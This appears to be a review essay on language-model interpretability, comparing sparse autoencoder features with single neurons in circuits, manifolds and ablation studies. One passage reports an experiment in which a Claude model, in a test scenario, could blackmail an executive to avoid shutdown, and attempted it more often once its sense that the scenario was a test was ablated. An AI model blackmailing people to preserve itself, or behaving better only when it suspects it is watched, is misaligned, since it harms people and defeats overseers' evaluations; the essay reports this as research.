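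Cao and colleagues' Tree SAE builds the hierarchy into the dictionary by assigning each narrow feature to a broader one and letting it be active only when the broader one is. On GPT-2 small, more of its pairs met both conditions than pairs from Matryoshka or TopK SAEs, and the Tree SAE matched Matryoshka SAEs on absorption. Its advantage on pairs is unsurprising, because its design enforces coverage and its loss encourages the second condition. The Tree SAE also had more permanently inactive features, and some of its pairs still did not meet both conditions.

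### Atoms and molecules

Leask and colleagues' results suggest that larger dictionaries contain compound features. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* concludes nearly the opposite, that small dictionaries contain the compound features and larger ones separate them.

The uniqueness theorem from the first section assumes that each activation combines at most K directions from a list of M, and that the data cover every combination of K directions well. The directions are atomic because no other dictionary has as few features in total and as few active at once. Any dictionary that describes every activation exactly needs at least K active features on some activations, and at least 2K on some if it has fewer than M features.

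Someone who often sees a tree beside a sidewalk might invent the word "sidewalktree". It replaces two words with one, but describing a tree on its own then takes "sidewalktree" plus another new word, "nosidewalk". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" are more efficient once people need to describe both situations.

The paper tested three predictions on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. The researchers trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on 90 million texts.

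The first prediction is that many features of a small SAE also appear in every larger one. About 70% of the features in SAEs with 4,096 features had a match, with a cosine of at least 0.7, in all five larger SAEs. The second is that SAEs trained on different texts share features. Between 26% and 59% of features matched across pairs of datasets, compared with at most 15% of principal components, the directions along which data vary most. The third is that large enough SAEs recover both broad features and their special cases. The two largest sizes recovered them best for word beginnings, places and species.

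Recovery of words starting with "a" first fell as the dictionary grew and then rose again. The dip disappeared when the researchers allowed the smaller SAEs as many active features as the largest. This suggests that allowing too few active features (too low an L0) causes much of the splitting, which fits Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's finding that SAEs with too low an L0 learn mixtures of features.

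It might also explain the disagreement with Leask and colleagues. Their two smallest SAEs had an L0 of about 35 and 40, whereas the number of active features rose from 32 to 128 in the atomic-features experiment as the dictionaries grew. Training a wide dictionary with few active features strongly favors combining "blue" and "square" into a single "blue square" feature.

The theory treats compounds in small SAEs as "molecules". In one SAE with 4,096 features, a single feature was active on data transformation, electrical transformers and the Transformers franchise, and the largest SAE had separate features for these. But the paper uses the largest SAE's features as stand-ins for atoms, so this example assumes they are closer to atomic.

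The results are good evidence that some SAE features persist across dictionary sizes and datasets. They are weaker evidence about ordinary language models, which keep an activation for every token and use it to predict the next token. The tests also didn't include ablations, so they don't measure causal influence.

### Features that occur together

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) looked for features that occur in the same texts. It recorded whether each feature was active anywhere in a text sample, then calculated the mutual information between every pair, which measures how much knowing whether one feature is active reduces uncertainty about the other. Dividing by the features' entropies gives a score from 0 to 1.

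If two features are each active in 10% of samples, the score is 1 when they always occur together and 0 when they occur independently. It is about 0.19 if half of the samples with one feature also have the other, and 0.03 if the two never occur together. The researchers kept the top 1% of pairs as links and used an algorithm to find densely connected groups of features. After they removed groups of fewer than four features, 814 groups remained.

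These groups help sort a large dictionary by subject, but we can learn little from them about how the model works. Two features can occur in the same sample without ever being active on the same token. A model trained on football reports will also represent stadiums and goalkeepers in the same texts whether or not any later layer combines them.

### Circles and curves

The score of 0.03 shows why this method tends to miss features that cover different parts of one shape. Leask and colleagues describe an early example from 2024, when Engels and colleagues found a cluster of GPT-2 SAE features whose reconstructions of the names of the days of the week formed a circle.

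Suppose the seven days of the week are equally spaced around a circle of radius 1. Four features pointing right, left, up and down can cover the circle, with one or two active on each day. With seven features, one for each day, only one has to be active at a time. For a point at 45 degrees, the sparsity penalty in units of λ is 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.41 with the four features, but only 1 with a feature pointing straight at it. So separate features can give a lower loss even when the model uses the whole circle.

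The circular arrangement of the days affects steering. If Monday is at (1, 0) and Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78), adding the full "Tuesday" feature to a Monday activation gives (1.62, 0.78). The result is halfway between the two days in angle, but 1.8 times as far from the centre as any day's own position. To change Monday into Tuesday, a researcher has to remove the Monday feature and add the Tuesday one, or rotate the activation around the circle.

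In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied manifolds in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, by which they mean curved shapes with few dimensions, such as a circle of days or a curve of temperatures. When they moved activations gradually between the average positions of two values, such as Wednesday and Thursday, the model's output probabilities changed smoothly. This is evidence that the model uses the shape, though the experiment didn't involve SAE features.

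One study distinguishes three ways an SAE can represent a manifold. In capture, a small fixed set of features spans the whole manifold and stays active throughout it. In shattering, each feature covers its own region. In dilution, many partly redundant features overlap. Across five SAE designs trained on Llama, the study found mostly dilution, because reconstructing a manifold took far more features than it has dimensions. Along the curve for years, for example, some features tracked the last digit and were active every ten years, while others tracked the decade.

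To find these groups without labels, the researchers used the Ising model, borrowed from the physics of magnets. Each feature i has a state sᵢ, which is +1 if it is active and −1 if it isn't, and the probability of a combination of states is proportional to

exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

The first sum runs over pairs of features and the second over single features. hᵢ accounts for how often feature i is active, and the coupling Jᵢⱼ measures how features i and j depend on each other given the other features. If "Paris" and "wine" occur together only because both accompany "France", their coupling should be near zero. Couplings should be positive between features that jointly span a shape and negative between features that divide it into separate regions.

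The couplings clearly separated the groups for three known shapes, those for colours, days and temperatures. A simpler measure, how often one feature is active when the other is, did so too. Similarity between decoder directions did not, although earlier work had used it to find such groups. The method also found a group that tracked how uncertain a scientific measurement was.

The test of similarity measures was small, with only three features for each shape. Bhalla and colleagues call their method a workaround, because features that respond to several things blur the couplings. They also argue that manifolds could explain why different training runs learn different features, which extends Gerasimov and colleagues' crowded-plane explanation to curved shapes.

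*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports a result that fits the idea that neighbouring values share a shape, though it uses J-lens vectors rather than sparse autoencoder features. Researchers asked a Claude model to silently count the characters in each line of a text. At the end of a 40-character line, the J-lens readout included "forty" along with 39, 41, 43, "thirty" and "fifty". A single on-off feature for 40 would not explain the neighbouring numbers, but the readout can't show whether the vectors trace a curve.

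### Roles and fillers

Features can also share parts without lying on a curve. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, propose that models combine a filler, such as the word "actor", with a role, such as the subject of a sentence. Each filler has a vector f and each role a vector r, and the model stores the sum of their products:

h = W × list(Σ f rᵀ) + b

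Here f rᵀ is the table of products of each entry of f with each entry of r, "list" flattens that table into a vector, and W and b map the vector to an activation.

Suppose "actor" is (1, 2), "chef" is (3, 1), the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1). Before W is applied, the two nouns in "the actor will see the chef" give (1, 2, 3, 1), and those in "the chef will see the actor" give (3, 1, 1, 2). If the model simply added the two nouns, both sentences would give (4, 3), which doesn't distinguish who sees whom.

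An SAE could give each pair its own feature, such as "actor as subject" and "actor as object". With these roles, the two features point along (1, 2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 2), which are at right angles. They also rarely activate together, so neither their directions nor their coactivation would show that both contain "actor".

Zhang and McCoy fitted this formula to sentences with one fixed pattern, using 77 occupations and five verbs, in three language models and three embedding models. They then calculated the weights of an SAE with one feature for each pair from the fitted vectors. These constructed SAEs explained 96% of the variance on average, slightly less than trained SAEs. Their features also matched the labelled pairs well, but the researchers had supplied the list of pairs, so the comparison with unsupervised TopK SAEs favours the constructed SAEs.

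They then tested whether the structure affects the models' output. In prompts such as "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", they changed the subject by adding the calculated difference between two pairs. Across layers and token positions, this had almost the same effect as swapping in an activation from another prompt, with correlations above 0.999 in all three language models.

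This is good evidence that the calculated differences work, but it doesn't show that the pairs share a filler. If every pair had its own unrelated direction, removing one pair's direction and adding another's would give the same edit. A better test is whether the formula predicts pairs that were missing from its training data, and in an exploratory experiment it did. Sentences outside a fixed template would be a harder test, because the researcher would first have to work out which roles the model uses.

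### Do groups have more influence than their members?

Features can compensate for each other or depend on each other, so ablating a group can have a larger or smaller effect than the separate ablations suggest. A test of whether a group matters as a unit should therefore compare the effect of ablating the whole group with the effect of ablating each member.

Researchers first have to choose which features to group. Ameisen and colleagues grouped similar features in attribution graphs by hand. *ADAG* (2026) automates much of this by comparing the inputs that drive two features and the outputs they promote. It sets negative similarities to zero, then takes the harmonic mean of the input and output similarities. For example, an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of 0.6 give 0.72, while 0.9 and −0.8 give zero, so features that push the output in opposite directions are not grouped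 together. The researcher still chooses the number of groups.

Another kind of group is the sets of features that Hoang and colleagues found active in almost every example of a prompt-dependent task. They called these features pointer-like, because they seem to help the model find or apply information rather than represent a particular fact. Their joint ablations at the last token of the prompt left these accuracies on questions that Gemma-2-2B had answered correctly, with the number of removed features in brackets:

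| Task | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a word from an earlier sequence | 95.7% (5) | 65.1% (5) | 64.3% (4) |
| Label a list of words | 76.5% (25) | 18.4% (9) | 19.9% (14) |
| Apply a made-up rule | 71.3% (78) | 47.1% (22) | 17.9% (20) |
| Translate a word | 89.9% (27) | 72.9% (14) | 66.0% (16) |

Removing random control sets of features, matched for size, frequency and strength, left average accuracy between 92% and 99%. Four of the five TopK features for copying were also among the nine for labelling, which suggests that the model uses them for a more general operation. None of the task sets included a feature that Hoang and colleagues had selected for facts about countries.

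The ablations don't show that the features work as a unit, because the researchers did not report the effect of removing each one alone, and one feature could account for most of the damage. The matching also doesn't ensure that the edits are the same size. Nine features of strength 1 add up to a vector of length 3 if their directions are at right angles, and about 6.7 if every pair has a cosine of 0.5. If the selected features point in more similar directions than the random ones, removing them is a bigger edit.

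*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) seems to give a counterexample. It studied GPT-2 features for particular names in the Mary-and-John task from the previous section. Removing one feature lowered the correct name's lead by an average of 0.67 logits when the feature's name was the answer, and barely affected other prompts. Removing fifteen such features together still left the model correct on 98% of prompts. But if most of the fifteen were for different names, each prompt lost only one or two relevant features, so the experiment was a weak test of whether features for the same name compensate for one another.

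*When Trees Are Not Enough* (2026) compares single features with pairs more directly. It trains an SAE that learns links between its features. Ablating that SAE's leading feature for a concept changed the output by 3.91 logits on average, compared with 3.23 for an ordinary SAE. For 20 of 26 concepts, the ordinary SAE's two leading features had to be ablated together to exceed the effect of the linked SAE's single feature. Ordinary SAEs therefore seem to spread some concepts over several features, although removing two features is also a larger edit than removing one.

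What looks like a group may also be a single unit that the method lists under many names. In the J-lens study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read lists of 80 words. When the words were unrelated, only about six of the words already read appeared among the top 25 J-lens tokens at any comma, counting all workspace layers. When the words belonged to one category, nearly all 80 appeared within the first few items, before the model had read most of them. When a list switched from animals to colours, a single colour word displaced most of the animals.

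The researchers take this to mean that many J-lens vectors together represent the category, but a single "animal" direction could produce the same readout. Suppose each animal's J-lens vector is 0.8 times a shared direction plus 0.6 times a direction of its own. An activation of 5 times the shared direction then gives every animal a score of 4. Removing the component along the "shark" vector alone would cut every other animal's score by nearly two thirds, to 1.44.

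The list experiment only reads activations, so it can't separate these explanations. Another experiment used a test scenario in which the model could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. When the researchers ablated 28 related J-lens vectors, for tokens such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation", the share of responses that described the scenario as a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. Ablating the group clearly affected behaviour, but the researchers compared it only with the unedited model, so removing "fake" alone might have had much of the same effect.

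## Are single neurons better causal units than SAE features?

Researchers have to train an SAE, label examples or average gradients to get the directions compared above, but every model comes with neurons. Interpretability research began with neurons and moved away from them because they seemed to mix unrelated concepts. The best-known example was a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that was active on both cat faces and the fronts of cars. When Bricken and colleagues scored neurons in their one-layer language model on a 14-point rubric, the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project from the same year found 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable by its most generous measure. Superposition seemed to explain why neurons mix concepts, and SAEs offered a way to separate them.

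Researchers did surprisingly little to test the advantage of SAEs over neurons directly. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) noted in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* that earlier work suggested SAE features had cleaner meanings than neurons, but that nobody had compared the two quantitatively. Similarly, in work on circuits, Ameisen and colleagues had compared transcoder features with neurons chosen by strength, but not with neurons traced by the same gradient method as the features.

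### Circuits made of neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that circuits of neurons can be as small and as accurate as circuits of SAE features. Neurons had done far worse in earlier comparisons, and two changes closed the gap.

The first change was to count the right numbers as neurons. In a model such as Llama 3.1 8B, an MLP neuron multiplies two readings of the residual stream, called the gate and the up value:

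h = SiLU(gate) × up

SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. The neuron multiplies its activation h by its own fixed output direction w and adds the result to the residual stream. Earlier circuit studies used the entries of the MLP's output, summed over all neurons, as their "neurons". If one neuron has h = 2 and w = (0.3, −0.5, 0.4, 0.7), it adds (0.6, −1.0, 0.8, 1.4) to the stream. Describing that change takes one neuron or four output entries. In Llama 3.1 8B the output has 4,096 entries, and a single neuron can change nearly all of them.

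Arora and colleagues tested this on subject-verb agreement, using pairs such as "The parents" and "The parent". Here m is the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the wrong one. They ranked units by attribution on 300 pairs, kept the top k as the circuit, set every other unit to its average activation, and measured m on 40 new pairs. The score is

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

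where m(nothing) is the result with every unit set to its average. A second score, completeness, uses the same formula after removing the circuit and keeping the rest. (Integrated gradients have a different property with the same name.) If m is 4 for the model, 0 for nothing, 3.8 for the circuit alone and 0.2 without the circuit, faithfulness is 0.95 and completeness 0.05. A perfect circuit scores 1 and 0.

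Using neurons instead of output entries made the circuits about 100 times smaller. SAE features still did somewhat better until the researchers also replaced integrated gradients, which need several backward passes and can be imprecise.

Their replacement, relevance patching (RelP), treats each nonlinear step as multiplication by a fixed number. For example, SiLU(z) is z times a factor between 0 and 1, so RelP records that factor on the given text and holds it constant while computing the gradient. It treats normalisation and attention patterns the same way. In the earlier example of min(z, 1) at z = 4, the plain gradient is 0 and misses the effect. If we write the output as z × ¼ and hold the ¼ fixed, the attribution is 4 × ¼ = 1, which matches the ablation and takes only one backward pass.

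Gradient attribution overcounts when two values are multiplied. If the gate and up value contribute factors of 2 and 3, the neuron's activation is 6, and gradient attribution gives each factor credit for all 6. RelP halves the gradient at each product, so each factor gets 3 and the credits add up to 6. RelP's changes affect only the attribution, and the researchers tested the resulting circuits in the original model.

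With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, about as good as features from SAEs trained on MLP outputs. RelP improved the results for those SAEs only slightly. When the researchers gave the method only the original sentences, without their pairs, neurons needed considerably smaller circuits than the alternatives.

Allowing a circuit to include an SAE's whole reconstruction error as a single unit favoured SAEs in the comparison. However, the main test used LlamaScope SAEs, and Cho and colleagues' deletions suggest that this family may spread a word over several features. Tests on two Gemma 2 models with Gemma Scope SAEs supported the same conclusion.

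Subject-verb agreement is also an easy task, since the answer depends on whether one noun is singular or plural. On the more varied tasks that Li and Subramani used, neuron circuits and feature circuits both changed a great deal from one example to the next, so this variation isn't much of an argument for SAEs.

### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also traced a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which Anthropic had studied with transcoders. The method returned 257 neurons. They picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, and these fell into the same six groups that Anthropic had found in a different model: capitals, states, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". They multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. Five of the groups changed the model's top answer in the expected way, while the "state" group didn't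 change it. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states.

Changing the activation of one "say a capital" neuron in layer 23 could by itself flip the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 questions of this kind. Few SAE features in the earlier experiments had such a consistent effect, although these 50 questions all had the same form.

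The 23 neurons are an interpretable selection from 257 with high attribution. The researchers had already excluded 12 neurons by hand, and they acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. The connections are far more numerous. For subject-verb agreement, it took about 100,000 edges among the top 1,000 neurons to reach 80% faithfulness.

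An exploratory post on the forum LessWrong, *do we need sparsity afterall*, reports that changing about five neurons in a late layer was sometimes enough to flip a model's decision. Refusals were spread across more neurons. Changing large sets of neurons worked less well because their combined effect no longer matched the sum predicted from gradients.

### How many neurons have one job?

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that the field was wrong to give up on neurons. Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, started the OpenAI project that found 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

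A gated neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and the sign determines whether the neuron adds w to the stream or subtracts it. Cammarata treats each of these two sides, or poles, as a separate unit. His main figure for language models comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model, in which he estimates that about 90% of poles mainly do a single job, though many also respond to a few minor, similar cases. About 7% do two related jobs, and he can't yet explain the remaining 2–4%.

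Counting a neuron's positive and negative poles separately makes the comparison with SAEs fairer, because an SAE feature's activation can't be negative either. But it also makes neurons look more specialized. If 90% of poles had one function and a neuron's two poles were independent, only 81% of neurons would have one function on each side, and those two functions could still be unrelated.

The percentage also depends on whether the auditor counts weak activations. One neuron is strongly active on the *Titanic* and weakly active on other voyages and on steam engines, so it seems to have several related jobs unless the threshold is high enough to exclude the weak activations. The audit's tools also made some neurons seem to have extra jobs. For example, the *Titanic* neuron was also active before the word "boat", which the audit missed because it looked only at the preceding text. In small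 samples that Cammarata checked more closely, about 97% of poles were not arbitrary mixtures, counting only strong activations.

Cammarata thinks most of the remaining mixtures come from what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to detect related patterns during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Under superposition, a model would combine concepts because they rarely occur together, and we would learn almost nothing from the combination. He reinterprets the cat-and-car neuron as a detector of V shapes. When he retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary architectural improvements but the same size and data, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret.

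The jump from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in his newsletter post *I Can See Everything*. The models, tools and standards all changed. Cammarata's return to GPT-2 XL gives a closer comparison. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons. That figure depends much more on what counts as one meaning than on sampling error, which is about 2 percentage points.

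### What counts as one job?

According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Neel Nanda found the work interesting but thought it defined a neuron with a single meaning too loosely. He also thought several of its examples still looked polysemantic, meaning they responded to unrelated things. He called it "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

The history of the "do it yourself" neuron explains why the three patterns share it, and Cammarata can fairly say that the grouping isn't arbitrary. But someone who labelled the neuron "iy" and used it as a detector would still get false alarms. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists five standards that researchers use for a unit with one meaning, and a unit can meet one while failing another. The standards are that the unit is active on a coherent set of inputs, that it reliably detects a concept,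 that a short description fits it, that it has a single causal role, and that it cannot be split into smaller parts.

An auditor who looks hard enough may also find a theme in anything. Heap and colleagues showed that SAE features from a model with random weights can get good descriptions. Comparing neurons with SAE features would require scoring both, along with random directions, in the same audit.

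*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study from Goodfire, relies less on judgment about themes. The researchers traced which earlier parts of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B drive each neuron and which later parts use its output, then grouped the cases into modes, or distinct computational roles. Most neurons had a single mode or one with far more causal weight than the others, though the researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

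Most of a neuron's influence came from its extreme activations, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. By comparison, in Braun and colleagues' experiment, replacing one layer of GPT-2 small with an ordinary SAE's reconstruction raised the loss by 4.6%, although the models are very different. Neurons are still much less sparse than SAE features. If 7.8% of the 14,336 neurons in a Llama 3.1 8B layer were active, that would be about 1,100 per token, while many public SAEs average fewer than 100 active features per token.

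The researchers also tested descriptions that AI agents wrote for the neurons. Given only a description, a judge model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a passage. This test was easy because the alternative was random text. In a harder test, they ablated the neuron and put back activations simulated from its description. For strong activations, this recovered 73% of the recoverable damage.

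Nanda also objects, Hindustan Times reports, that researchers who understand some of what a neuron does can't easily guarantee that they have the whole picture. He suggests that a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with one for socks. The objection applies equally to SAE features, which also combine and have incomplete descriptions. Cammarata expects the problem to shrink as researchers describe more of a network, because each explanation has to fit the neurons around it. That is plausible, but he says the broader hope, that this could be most of what interpretability needs, is highly speculative.

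### What a neuron contributes

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) used the J-lens to read the concepts in each neuron's output direction. They checked their readings by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. An automated description based on when the neuron activates does not mention John, but in both cases the neuron adds "John" to the residual stream. It therefore has a fairly clean single causal role, even though the inputs that activate it look like a mixture.

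In the cases they sampled, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Cammarata's 7% is a different measure, which counts poles with two related jobs. The low rate is partly due to the architecture, because a neuron's output always lies along the same line, whatever text activates it. But the architecture doesn't guarantee that this line has one readable meaning, so the result is still informative. The 1% estimate depends on the J-lens, which can miss concepts that have no token of their own.

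They also found that a neuron's output means roughly the same thing in most layers, so a later layer can use it without another component having to translate it first. Facts were more spread out, and making a model get one wrong usually required changing many neurons, although most of them represented concepts related to the fact.

### Are neurons causally central?

Unlike SAE features, neurons leave no reconstruction error and don't depend on an SAE's random seed, dictionary size or training text. They are also convenient for comparing a model before and after fine-tuning, since the same neuron exists in both versions. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used such comparisons to help an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

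They also chose neurons for detection and steering without labelled examples. The neurons were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text, but they steered about as well as trained methods. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on. This is a good account of its causal role because the model adds that vector when the neuron is active, whereas an SAE feature might be a mixture that no single part of the model writes.

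But a neuron can be a real part of the model and still have very little influence. Suppose that 40 neurons each add 0.25 along the same direction, for a total of 10, which later layers read. Ablating one neuron reduces the total to 9.75, while ablating an SAE feature for that direction in the residual stream removes all 10. The neurons explain how the model wrote the information, and the feature describes what later layers receive. If many neurons contribute to a typical fact, as Shone and Dunlap found, the feature may be the more influential unit even though no single component of the model corresponds to it. Attention heads also add to the total, and a list of neurons leaves them out.

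The results are therefore a bigger problem for SAEs trained on MLP outputs, where neurons are an alternative that needs no extra training, than for SAEs trained on the residual stream. Arora and colleagues recommend comparing every new dictionary method with neurons, which seems right for any method applied to MLPs.

The limited direct evidence on connectivity doesn't favour neurons. In Gurnee and colleagues' gain test, neurons' output directions did no better than random ones, while the SAE features most aligned with the J-lens did much better. But that test leaves out the rest of the activation, so a neuron like the one that helps Llama name state capitals could score no better than a random direction and still determine the answer to a particular question.
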